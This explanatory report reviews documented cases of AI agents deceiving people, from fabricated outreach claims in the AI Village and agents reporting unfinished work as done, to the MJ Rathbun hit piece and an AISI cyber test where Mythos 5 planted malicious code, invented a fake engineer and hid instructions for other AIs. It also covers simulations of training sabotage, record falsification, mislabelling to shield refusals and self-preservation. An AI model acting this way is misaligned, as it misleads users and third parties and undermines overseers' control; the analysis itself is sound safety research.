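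Opus 4.1 is the best candidate for deception. Its memory file, which the software adds to every prompt, contained both its own note of the rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof. Tekofsky explains this as doublethink, meaning the model held two contradictory beliefs without noticing. That could account for the word "validated", which Opus 4.1 got from another agent it had no particular reason to doubt. It doesn't account for "deploying globally", because neither note contained anything like it. Opus 4.1 added that claim, which improved its sales pitch and contradicted the rejection in its own prompt. The record therefore suggests that it had the correct information, but nobody has shown that a recipient believed the email, so this was at most attempted deception.

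When Sonnet 3.7 made up usage figures for the puzzle, it described them in its chain of thought only as "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", without acknowledging that they were false. The Village has run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours, and Tekofsky reports no case of an agent writing down an intention to lie and then lying. Restarting Opus 4.1 without Sonnet 4.5's message in its memory, to see whether it still invented a global deployment, would provide better evidence, but Tekofsky describes no such test.

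The models behaved differently, as these examples from Tekofsky's review show.

| Model | What it told outsiders | What it reported about its work in the Village |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | It had followed a games channel "for years" | No example given |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Major healthcare organisations had deployed the puzzle | No example given |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Many teachers used the puzzle every day | It was winning at Mahjong, though it had not matched a single piece |
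| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Fictional testimonials for the puzzle | It had programmed a robot controller, though it had run no tests and had no robot |
| GPT-5 | Seven emails, with made-up endorsements | Nothing obviously false |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Seven truthful emails | It overstated some results and blamed its own misclicks on software bugs |
| o3 | No outreach emails | It had won a vote on its leadership, though 9 of 13 votes were against it |

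Tekofsky names Gemini 2.5 Pro the most honest agent so far, but seven emails are too few to support much of a ranking. The emails about the puzzle were mostly accurate at first and became inaccurate after five to ten messages, so Gemini may have stopped before reaching that point. Tekofsky suspects that GPT-5 would have got worse if it had sent dozens of emails.

Some of o3's falsehoods seem to have come from the way its memory worked. When it was asked to set up a Twitter account, it got stuck and invented a placeholder name and password. Tekofsky found that o3 often invented placeholder data and later treated them as real, which the other agents did not do. The agents' memory files are compressed summaries, and Tekofsky guesses that the compression drops the note saying the data are made up. If so, the agent no longer has a record that the name was invented when it repeats it, so the later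 statement is an error even though the first was a fabrication. An investigator who saw only the last prompt and the last message could not discover this.

Users had asked the agents to hold a public vote, and o3 announced a result in its own favour without looking at the count. Sonnet 3.7 then checked the count. In its announcement, o3 presented a convenient guess as a finding, but it cannot have been hiding the numbers because it had not seen them.

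### Work that agents report as finished

The Mahjong claim did no harm, but users rely on similar reports when they hand work to an agent. In the test tasks in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, agents made false reports of this kind. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay published in April 2026 by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes them in everyday work. The author had mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, often on very difficult projects where agents ran alone for long stretches, and expects far fewer problems in ordinary programming with a person closely involved.

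On large tasks with loose specifications, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone but said it had finished. Its closing summaries listed everything it had done, sometimes with tick marks, and left out or played down the rest. It tended to skip the harder parts, especially where no automatic check would reveal the gap. In one job, the author asked it to change how a program handled simultaneous operations. The agent wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed without running the new code. It described this in its report as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. When the author asked directly whether it had made the change, it said it had not.

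Another agent ran a script to set up some new computers. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent said only that the job was done. When the author started using the machines, found that they didn't work properly, and asked about it, the agent immediately said that the script had failed.

This minor incident fits the definition of deception better than anything in the Replit case. The agent's report gave the user a false belief when the correct information was already in the agent's own tool output. The evidence is still one person's recollection, with no published transcript. It also does not show whether the agent withheld the error to look successful or had merely learned to end tasks by reporting success.

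Redwood Research leans towards the second explanation. The author has not seen Anthropic's models lie "directly, clearly, and in an obviously intentional way", and suspects that training is to blame. When graders can't easily check work, they may reward a model for looking successful, and the model learns habits that make it look that way. The essay also describes motivated reasoning, or reasoning biased towards a conclusion that suits the model. Agents justified stopping by citing time limits that did not exist. When questioned, one of them said it had been looking for an excuse to stop. The author gives this answer little weight because models have limited insight into their own workings.

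One example in the essay doesn't fit that verdict well. To stop agents from quitting early, the author required them to output a set sentence before they could exit, something like a declaration that they had completed the whole checklist. Agents sometimes output it when they hadn't, and the author calls the statement "clearly a lie". It was certainly false, and the agent had the record of its own work. But agents couldn't exit without the sentence, and a model may produce it much as people tick a box to say they have read the terms and conditions. The case for intent would be stronger if agents made the false declaration only when it let them exit and otherwise admitted the gaps. Their quick admissions when asked directly suggest that they did, though a direct question also prompts the agent to check its work again.

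There is little data on how often this happens. The author saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time on some kinds of task, usually without making this clear in its report, but doubts that the figure applies widely. The essay also cites Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests, for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. On impossible tasks, that model resorted to reward hacking (satisfying the measure of success without doing the work) about 20% of the time, even with clear instructions not to. This figure measures cheating under test conditions, not how often the model then misdescribed the result to a user.

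Anthropic's overall assessment is much more favourable. Its system card calls Mythos Preview "the best-aligned model that we have released to date by a significant margin". Both descriptions could be accurate. An essay from Redwood Research argues that misbehaviour is most common at the limit of what a model can do, so a fixed set of tests gets easier with each generation while users move on to harder work. The author concedes that unusual working habits explain part of the gap, but also suspects that Anthropic has tuned its models to do well on its own measures and may have a commercial interest in understating problems. The essay gives about a 70% chance that these behaviours will be greatly reduced within a year, but expects similar ones to persist on work that even experts find hard to judge.

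For now, users can have a second AI review the work. This usually gives a fairly accurate picture, but reviewers miss cheating more often if nobody tells them to look for it, and a confident write-up by the first agent can mislead them. With a set of checks tailored to the problem, the author resolved roughly 80% of one aspect of it and 50% of another. When an AI reviewer pointed out a gap, the working agent often replied that it was a documented limitation or a matter for future work. The agent was much more responsive when a human even hinted that something was missing, but this is of limited use to people who delegate work so they don't have to read it.

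## The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer, and whose model was hard to identify

In February 2026, a coding agent called "MJ Rathbun" wrote an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer matplotlib maintainer, after he turned down its code. The agent's operator had delegated nearly everything to it, including its replies to strangers. Shambaugh was a third party, like the charities that the AI Village contacted. The incident was not part of a safety test, and there is no sign that anyone had removed a model's safeguards. The operator eventually came forward, but the published accounts still do not establish which model wrote the article.

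### A refused contribution

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts on the case, Shambaugh explains that AI-written contributions had been overwhelming the project's volunteers, so they required a human who could show that they understood any new code. The problem had grown worse with the release two weeks earlier of OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an agent a personality and leave it running on their own computers.

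The agent had picked a task labelled "Good first issue", a small speed improvement that Shambaugh had found himself. He had written it up, which took longer than coding it would have, because the project keeps such tasks for beginners to learn on. He closed the agent's proposal as a matter of routine. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to justify the change, whoever submitted it.

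The agent answered with a link to an article on its own blog, dated 11 February, and a comment that Willison reproduces: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." The article, about 1,100 words long, used Shambaugh's own contributions to call him a hypocrite, included personal information from the web, and claimed that he felt threatened by a machine that could do his work. A second post drew lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable". The agent later apologised, but the article stayed up and the agent kept proposing code to other projects.

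The article was mainly an attempt to pressure Shambaugh, with some fabrication and probably some deception. Shambaugh says it presented hallucinated details as fact, which is fabrication. The agent also speculated about his motives, but introduced this as what it thought had happened. The better case for deception is that the article blamed the refusal on prejudice against AI and left out that the task was labelled as meant for newcomers. The agent had presumably read that label, but nobody outside has seen how it interpreted it. The agent did not pretend to be human and argued under its own name, whereas an agent in AISI's July test invented people to support its code.

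Shambaugh compares the case to the blackmail that AI models attempted in Anthropic's earlier experiments. The comparison goes a little too far, because a blackmailer demands something in return for silence, and this agent published everything at once. Still, the agent's article did persuade people. Shambaugh estimates, from his own impression rather than a survey, that a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked to its blog and not to his account or the full discussion.

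### The press article with invented quotations

On Friday 13 February, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the dispute that attributed to Shambaugh's blog several sentences he had never written. One was a warning that agents could "research individuals, generate personalized narratives, and publish them online at scale". Shambaugh had set up his blog to block AI scrapers, and he guessed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and made up plausible quotations instead. The quotations were close to his real views, so an editor had little reason to doubt them.

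Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) retracted the article two days later and admitted that an AI tool had generated the quotations. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, editor-in-chief Ken Fisher said a review of recent work had found no other cases. Futurism later confirmed that Ars Technica had dismissed its senior AI reporter. OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026), another machine-written summary, mentions both ChatGPT and an experimental tool based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but doesn't make clear which produced the false quotations.

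There is no sign that either tool intended to mislead anyone, and Ars Technica published the error because its staff did not check the quotations against the blog. Shambaugh treats the retraction as an example of accountability working, since readers knew which publication to blame and its staff had reputations to protect. He asked the site to state the reason for the retraction more clearly, because some readers had concluded that the whole story about the agent was false. Nobody could hold the agent to account in the same way, because nobody knew who was running it.

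### Whether anyone told the agent to do it

Many people doubted that the agent had acted alone. Schneier (2026) shared the story on his security blog in *Malicious AI*, where one reader, Daniel Feenberg, objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. Another suspected that a man had used prompts to produce bad code and then a rant defending it. A third, Clive Robinson, doubted that any current model would do this without some prompting. Another reader, Winter, replied that people experienced with OpenClaw considered it technically possible, because the software can turn a model's text into actions and keeps a lasting memory on the operator's machine.

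The best public evidence is the timing of the agent's activity on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code. Shambaugh used a method from a reader, Robert Lehmann, and found that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the article eight hours after this activity began. A person typing every message by hand could hardly have kept this up. But the pattern fits equally well with the operator giving one short order and the agent then working automatically for hours.

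The operator then came forward anonymously and, in a statement that Shambaugh quotes, described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent was to find bugs, fix them, submit the fixes and blog about its work. It also set its own reminders to check for replies. The operator mostly sent messages of five to ten words, and when the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

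The operator denies having ordered the attack or read the article before publication, and says they responded to the criticism that followed only by telling the agent to "act more professional". In Shambaugh's copy of the statement, one line reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The surrounding lines suggest that a "not" is missing, but the slip is awkward because the statement is the main testimony about who was in charge. The operator left the agent running for six days after the article appeared and did not explain why. The Decoder reports that the operator apologised to Shambaugh, who found the apology half-hearted.

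The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, the file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right, to champion free speech, and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how mild the file was, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. The agent could edit the file itself, and the operator did not know when the lines about standing firm and free speech were added.

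Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent wrote and published the article without direction at 75%. He gives 20% to an operator who ordered or approved it, and 5% to a human posing as an agent. The low figure for a human impostor seems well supported by the 59 hours of activity, but the split between the other two is much less certain. Shambaugh points out that the agent researched and wrote too fast for a person, which shows that a machine did the writing but not whether an operator ordered or approved it. He also argues that a troll was unlikely to let the agent apologise and then stop attacking people, which is reasonable but not strong. Much of the remaining evidence depends on believing an anonymous person with a motive to play down their own part.

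Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people assume whether the operator ordered the attack. If the operator did, harassment has become easy and hard to trace, and if not, software attacked a person who stood in its way. The difference is small for the victim, but it matters more to those who have to prevent a repeat. A developer could train its models to refuse an order to smear somebody, but an attack that nobody ordered calls for limits on what an agent may do without being asked. If OpenClaw had held every blog post until the operator approved it, an inattentive operator could not have published this one by accident.

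### Tracing an agent to an operator and a model

An outsider could see the agent's account, code, comments and blog, and the time of each action. Willison noticed a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji in the profile, which pointed to OpenClaw, a project with a crustacean theme. The blog had the usual signs of machine writing, such as bold phrases and short leading questions. An outsider could tell from these clues that this was an AI agent running on OpenClaw, but not which model it used, because OpenClaw works with models from many companies.

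Writing style is a poor guide to which model an agent uses. One reader of Shambaugh's blog guessed that this one was "Qwen K2 Instruct", a name that seems to combine two different model families, Qwen and Kimi K2. Posting times were also a poor guide to the operator's location. Shambaugh plotted the agent's activity by hour of the day, but the pattern seemed to reflect when Americans were online, because much of that activity was replying to them.

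The person running an OpenClaw agent is hard to find because the agent needs no registration. Moltbook, a social network for such agents, requires only an unverified account on X. GitHub presumably has sign-up and connection records, but these are not public. Shambaugh therefore asked anyone who claimed to run the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. A matching key shows only that the claimant controls the account, so what they say about the agent could still be false.

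Only the operator had the configuration, the messages to the agent, the full record of its tool calls, and the settings that determined which model was active when. Matching those settings to the hour of publication could have identified the model that wrote the article. SOUL.md's edit history would also have shown whether the operator or the agent wrote the combative lines. But Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server. A copy of SOUL.md that the agent had posted to the blog matches the operator's version except for some missing lines at the end. This only weakly confirms the operator's version, because the operator could also post to the blog.

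A developer that runs a model on its own servers receives each request from an agent along with the customer's account details, and can keep the text for some time. The developer receives nothing if the operator runs an openly available model on a private computer.

The records in this case were scattered because the operator used several models from several providers, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports. Shambaugh names none of them in his account of the statement, but he writes that because there were several, "no one company had the full picture". It isn't clear whether the operator intended this. One company's model might have looked up a programmer's past work, a request that would have looked harmless on its own, while another's wrote the blog post.

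The company whose model wrote the article could still have noticed the attack. According to SOUL.md, its personality file, the agent started each session fresh and should read its files to remember who it was. The model had therefore probably just received that file and some account of the refusal when it produced a long attack on a named private person. A monitor at the company could have flagged this exchange without knowing what else the agent had done. Once the article was public, any company that still had its records could also have searched them for the same sentences. None of the accounts mentions a developer doing so, and requiring incident reports to name the model would achieve little if nobody searched the records to identify it.

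Public evidence also deteriorates quickly. Shambaugh found that chatbots often stopped partway when he asked them to research the case, and he attributed this to the companies' safety filters. Two of his readers explained it differently, saying that people had filled the agent's GitHub pages with a piece of text that makes Claude models refuse to continue. One of them also reported many attempts to plant hidden instructions there. An investigator who sent a model to those pages now would be testing it on different material from what the agent saw in February.

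### Anthropic's simulations from summer 2026

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on 13 July 2026, cites the Rathbun case as a real-world warning. It says that an autonomous agent published the article to coerce the maintainer into reversing his decision. That is more definite than the evidence allows, given Shambaugh's own odds. But the study's experiments provide complete transcripts from identified models, which the real case lacks.

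The study covers 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. In the main agent scenarios, another AI model, the auditor, played the people and simulated the tools, so no real person was deceived. The researchers ran each of these scenarios 20 times per model and used GPT-5.5 to classify the transcripts. They distinguish harmful compliance, where a model helps a user do wrong, from agentic misalignment, where it works against the user for reasons of its own. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Rathbun case was harmful compliance or agentic misalignment.

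In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to a planned training run that would remove a model's ability to withdraw consent, but the project lead has overruled the objection. In the trial that the study describes in most detail, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a file so that the training would change nothing, then reported that everything had gone well. Gemini admitted what it had done when the lead asked specific questions before release. This is clear deception by the evidence standard used for the earlier cases, because the transcript shows the agent planning to intervene "subtly" and leaving the change out of its summary. Most other models that interfered told the team.

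In another, a startup founder called Marcus is closing his company and wants to hide from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. GPT-5.5 drafted a reply to a suspicious investor that attributed the missing money to ordinary closing costs. It later removed the payment from a spreadsheet at Marcus's request, but refused to rewrite the board minutes. In other runs it refused to send the misleading notice at all, or warned the investors from Marcus's laptop after he told it to stop.

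In a third scenario, an assistant at an AI company discovers that a published safety claim may be false, and managers tell it to drop the matter. The researchers counted how often each model then sent confidential material outside the company without permission. The table gives the number of runs out of 20 in which each model did each of these things.

| Model | Secretly interfered with the training run | Altered records to protect the founder | Leaked confidential material |
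| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 17 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No figure given | 13 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
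| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 17 | 0 |

These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios against particular models. A low score may only mean that they didn't find a version of the scenario that would make that model misbehave. The samples are also small. A model that never misbehaves in 20 runs could still have a true misbehavior rate of up to about 16%, by the study's method for calculating error bars.

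The study doesn't report how often agents pressured people, the conduct closest to the Rathbun article. In one run of the leak scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 could not contact outsiders itself, so it pressured a frightened junior employee called Jenny. It gave her evidence, reminded her what was at stake and drafted a question for her to post, while assuring her that she need not act. The researchers could not reliably count such cases automatically because each message looked reasonable by itself. In a single transcript from a separate scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to coerce a colleague on behalf of a user who wanted the colleague's vote. It found a confidential personnel note and drafted a veiled threat based on it.

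Some of the clearest evidence comes from a simpler experiment, in which models judged whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. The other model had refused on ethical grounds in all 18 transcripts, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When told that this label would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. When told that the opposite label would be penalised, it did so in 16.7%. For Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts were the same, so ignorance can't explain the difference, and in some cases the models acknowledged the refusal in their reasoning before giving the false label.

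The Claude models mislabelled less often when they had the option to decline, but they still gave the wrong label in 4.4% to 26.7% of calls where the truthful one would train refusals away. Models from other companies did much better in the original version, with error rates between 1.1% and 14.4%. But this comparison favours them, because the refusing model was always a Claude model and was defending values that Claude models tend to share.

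The sabotage result is especially hard to interpret because the models may have recognised that they were being tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model. It interfered secretly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, but these numbers are too small to show whether suspecting a test made any difference. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Lynch and colleagues cite earlier work in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test raised its blackmail rate from zero to about 7%.

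The researchers also wrote a scenario, inspired by the Rathbun case, in which an operator tells an OpenClaw agent to close its open proposals and shut down. Gemini copied its memory files to a public blog and asked readers to preserve them. When told to remove the copy, it took down the visible request and made a secret one. The researchers report no rate for this behaviour, and the scenario involves an agent resisting its own operator, not attacking a maintainer who has refused its code.

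## The July 2026 test in which an agent created fake people to press a software maintainer

Five months after the matplotlib dispute, another agent tried to get its code, which was malicious, into an open-source project. This time the operator was the UK government's AISI, which held the transcripts and knew that the model was Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI disclosed the case on 4 August 2026.

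### A hacking exercise with the internet switched on

AISI gives agents hacking tasks on cyber ranges. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) describes these as sandboxed environments that mimic corporate networks. Agents work alone over many steps on tasks such as finding a protected piece of data. In late July, AISI was comparing a new range with an existing one. Seven models made 122 runs, including 43 by Mythos 5 and 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

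The agents reached strangers through open internet access, which AISI had given them because a human attacker would have it and because the agents needed to download tools. AISI says it has been common practice in testing advanced models to grant such access and to switch off the developers' cyber classifiers (their filters against hacking). Virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) contrasts this with the OpenAI agents that exploited flaws in their sandbox and then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

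AISI also misconfigured the prompt in some runs, so the agent wrongly believed it could solve the task only by going outside the intended limits.

AISI had some warning that agents in these tests could misbehave. In April, according to AISI (2026), an OpenClaw agent in one of its sandboxes identified the organisation running it and one of the human operators, despite countermeasures. On 21 July, four days before the attack began, AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which found cheating in all the institute's cyber capability evaluations. In it, AISI warned that more capable models might find unforeseen ways to cheat or try harder to hide what they had done. Staff already read transcripts by hand for every published capability result, but they were checking whether cheating had inflated a score.

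### Why the agent chose this project

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Seventeen involved Mythos 5 and two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

That effort rested on a false inference. SC Media, which summarises AISI's technical report, says the agent had found an internet domain in its test machine's record of recent address lookups. While researching people online, it noticed that a real programmer's email address used the same domain, and it concluded that infecting this person's software would give it control of a computer in the exercise. The programmer had published two projects on GitHub, a network scanner called myNetwork and a program called myPhotos. Neither would have given the agent the access it was looking for.

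The agent was attempting a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software to reach the people who install it. NotPetya, which paralysed institutions across Ukraine in 2017, was an attack of this type. Such attacks are dangerous because users who would never open a suspicious file will often install an update from a project they trust. In a small open-source project, the main protection may be a single maintainer who decides which changes to accept.

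The agent researched the maintainers, set up accounts under invented names and submitted an update to myNetwork that contained hidden malicious code. On the page for myPhotos, it posted an ordinary-looking problem report with hidden instructions for the maintainer's AI coding assistant. It also emailed the maintainer and another programmer, sending some messages with malicious downloads meant to get it the login details it needed to approve its own update. Only some of these ways of getting the code accepted required a person to believe what the agent said.

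### The student who objected

AISI correctly credits a human maintainer with catching and refusing the malicious code, but a Reuters interview carried in NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student* shows that a bystander raised the alarm. The bystander, Sinan Can Demir, was a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas with no role in myNetwork. More than 20 companies had turned him down for internships over the summer, and he was looking for open-source projects to help with to improve his GitHub profile for employers.

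Demir found the malicious code and posted a warning on the project's page. Through an account called miraholt31, the agent replied that the update was harmless. It also altered the code and, according to SC Media, said the suspicious part was accidentally left over from private testing. The agent then used a second account to pose as "Lena Brandt", supposedly an engineer in Germany who used myNetwork. As Brandt, it claimed to have personally reviewed the update and found nothing wrong with it, and pressed the maintainer to accept it.

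Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone." He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Claude to help him assess it, which confirmed his first judgement. The maintainer eventually agreed and closed the proposal for security reasons. Anthropic's ordinary product had helped expose an attack by another Anthropic model, although one helpful answer is little evidence of how dependable the product is.

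Demir said he thought he was arguing with a human "because it was clearly lying to me." He learned it was an AI agent only when AISI contacted him.

This case fits the definition of deception better than any of the earlier ones. The agent had hidden the malicious code in the update, so it had the correct information when it called the update harmless. The change it made after Demir's warning is further evidence, because an honest contributor who had left something in by accident would not have needed to deny it first. The case also meets the formal test of intent, because the agent would have had no use for Lena Brandt if the maintainer had been certain to accept the update.

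The agent succeeded in creating some false beliefs but not others. Demir believed he was dealing with people, and for a while he doubted a correct conclusion about the code. The maintainer may also have believed that the two contributors were real, but rejected what they offered. By the traditional definition, the agent deceived Demir about who was writing and only attempted to deceive the maintainer about the update.

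Lena Brandt also differs from Sam and Big sis Billie because the agent created her without AISI asking for a German engineer. The agents in the AI Village had claimed an endorsement from a real charity, which could have denied it. Because Lena Brandt was fictional, she could not contradict the agent, which could also use her to answer objections. Her presence made Demir look outnumbered. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that this went beyond autonomous hacking to "interactive deception".

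Piergiorgio Ladisa, who studies supply-chain security, mentioned at least one earlier attempt by human hackers to trick an open-source maintainer into accepting malicious code. He is concerned about the scale at which agents could do this, because a person has to spend time keeping up a false identity, while an agent can maintain several at once, in many projects, with little effort. Maintainers cannot count on a stranger checking every update as carefully as Demir did.

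### Three days without an alarm

AISI dates the unsanctioned behaviour from 25 to 28 July, while the AI Incident Database lists its start as 26 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. The unusual connection triggered the alert, not the content of the agent's messages. If the agent had told the same lies over an ordinary connection, general monitoring would probably have had much less to detect.

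The team running the test began to review the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious update on GitHub. AISI declared a security incident, stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Its blog post puts containment at roughly an hour after "discovery" in one passage and within an hour of the alert in another. The difference is probably a matter of minutes, since the review started almost at once. The three days before the alert were far more serious, because the agent could write to strangers then.

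AISI had no live monitor on the evaluation, although it had the expertise to run one. On 23 July, two days before the behaviour began, it published early lessons from its attempts to defeat the internal monitors of leading AI companies. AISI also gave agents open internet access on its cyber ranges, where it told them to hack, though it already used finely tuned network controls in all its other evaluations. It had accepted the risk of open access when models were weaker, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as they improved.

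AISI later reviewed all 122 runs, and the transcripts evidently included some of the models' reasoning. AISI reports that the agent considered adopting a new identity after the public challenge, and that it planted hidden instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems would pick them up. Nobody could have learned either fact from the GitHub page alone. A live monitor with access to the same text might have flagged the plan before the agent sent its next message.

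The agent's reasoning does not show clearly whether it understood that real people were reading. AISI called the evidence mixed in its August blog post. Willison (2026) quotes the technical report's carefully worded line that the activity was directed at "what were, in practice, real people and organisations." The false inference about the email domain may have led the agent to treat the maintainer as part of the exercise.

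AISI had good reason to be cautious. In July, Anthropic said its models had attacked real targets in other cyber tests because they believed the targets were simulated. It later withdrew that claim, saying it had inferred too much about the models' beliefs from their written reasoning (Anthropic, 2026).

Even if the agent believed it was in a simulation, it still deceived Demir in the sense that matters to an investigator. It knew what its code did and stated the opposite, and Demir, a real person, believed it. The agent's belief about the simulation would affect how much investigators can infer from the incident about the model's willingness to harm people, and therefore about what it might do elsewhere.

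### Messages left for other agents

One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also posted instructions for reusing accounts and material it had left behind. Agents in later runs found and used these.

In OpenAI's account, as reported by CyberScoop, GPT-5.6 Sol reused GitHub credentials left by another agent to try to recover accounts. It also tried to use a server holding malicious material aimed at a software flaw. OpenAI said the set-up did not work, that it had no evidence of any real system contacting the server, and that the server was gone once the evaluation ended. OpenAI's statement does not make clear whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have done any of this without what the other agent had left behind.

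The 122 runs were not independent, because an early agent changed what later agents could find on the internet. Some of the 10 runs in which models misbehaved may therefore be continuations of a single episode. This is another reason not to use the figure of 10 in 122 to estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

Stopping the agent would not have been enough to contain the deception, because its accounts and messages were on GitHub, outside AISI's control, and would have stayed there after the runs ended. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left and to notify the users the agent had interacted with. GitHub told Reuters that it had suspended the fake accounts for breaking its rules on deception and hacking.

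### How AISI explains the behaviour

AISI describes the deception as a by-product of the agent's persistence in trying to complete its task. Nobody told the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI had told it to attack a network. Inventing a reviewer would be a much larger departure from the job for an agent that sells furniture, so the incident is weaker evidence about agents with peaceful tasks than about agents told to hack.

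One sceptic, quoted in Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* (2026), didn't find the behaviour very surprising. Models that are good at hacking have learned from many reports by penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, and those reports are full of tricks played on employees. This plausibly explains where the agent got the technique, but not why it used it on outsiders, since penetration testers work with the client's permission and within agreed limits. If the behaviour was predictable, that reflects badly on AISI, which says it did not anticipate anything of this extent and severity.

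The misconfigured prompts probably contributed to the behaviour. An agent that believes it has no permitted solution has more reason to look for a forbidden one, and AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards riskier methods. But in some runs the agent acted the same way even though it had the instructions it needed, so AISI concludes that the misconfiguration cannot fully explain the behaviour. This is reasonable, but the argument would be stronger if the agents in those runs had no contact with material left by earlier agents. AISI doesn't say in its blog post whether they had any.

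The agents had also not been told what they must not do on the internet, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons's account of the 35-page technical report, which lists five possible contributing factors. AISI had not thought such instructions clearly necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends. A sentence forbidding contact with real people would have been easy to add. It might not have been enough, given that Replit's agent had ignored a code freeze, but it would have shown whether the model respected a clear limit.

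### How much harm it did

AISI found no evidence that real-world harm resulted, though it says some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. A member of the public opened the malicious code, but in an isolated environment meant for handling such code. AISI doesn't attribute the outcome to its own precautions. It says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

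Describing the result as "no harm" also overlooks some harms to the people involved. Demir spent part of his summer defending a correct warning against two invented opponents, in public, on the site where he hoped employers would see his work. The maintainer had to investigate an attack that began with a false inference about an email address. Neither had agreed to take part in a government test. An evaluator who counts only infected computers will miss these harms, though they are small compared with those of a successful supply-chain attack.

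The incident seems unlikely to have been a stunt, although Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether incidents of this kind were meant to show off how powerful the developers' new tools are. AISI had to admit that its own test had targeted members of the public while nobody was watching. There is also evidence beyond AISI's word, as Reuters corroborated Demir's account with archived GitHub messages and emails from the time. AISI said it intended to have METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carry out an independent review, but the two were still working out the scope when AISI published its blog post.

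### What Anthropic and OpenAI said

NDTV's copy of the Reuters story says that Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment. But Digi24's Romanian version, *Cum a prins un student un agent AI*, says that Anthropic referred Reuters to a post on X, which said that the testing took place under deliberately permissive conditions that do not represent any of the company's production models.

The objection that the classifiers were off is fair. With them on, the model might never have managed to write the malicious code, and then it would have had nothing to lie about. But the classifiers exist to stop misuse in hacking, and switching them off does not instruct a model to invent people. The willingness to do that came from the model, at least under these conditions. A customer with the classifiers on would be using the same model for other work, and a classifier built to stop hacking would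 not obviously catch a false endorsement in, say, a sales email.

Anthropic later assessed four other incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber tests. That assessment doesn't cover the AISI case, but the company plans to assess those transcripts too. To put the four incidents in proportion, Anthropic points out that each involved a single instance of Claude working alone, and that Claude never tried to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence of what it had done. Those reassurances don't apply to AISI's test, in which Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and one agent left accounts and instructions for others.

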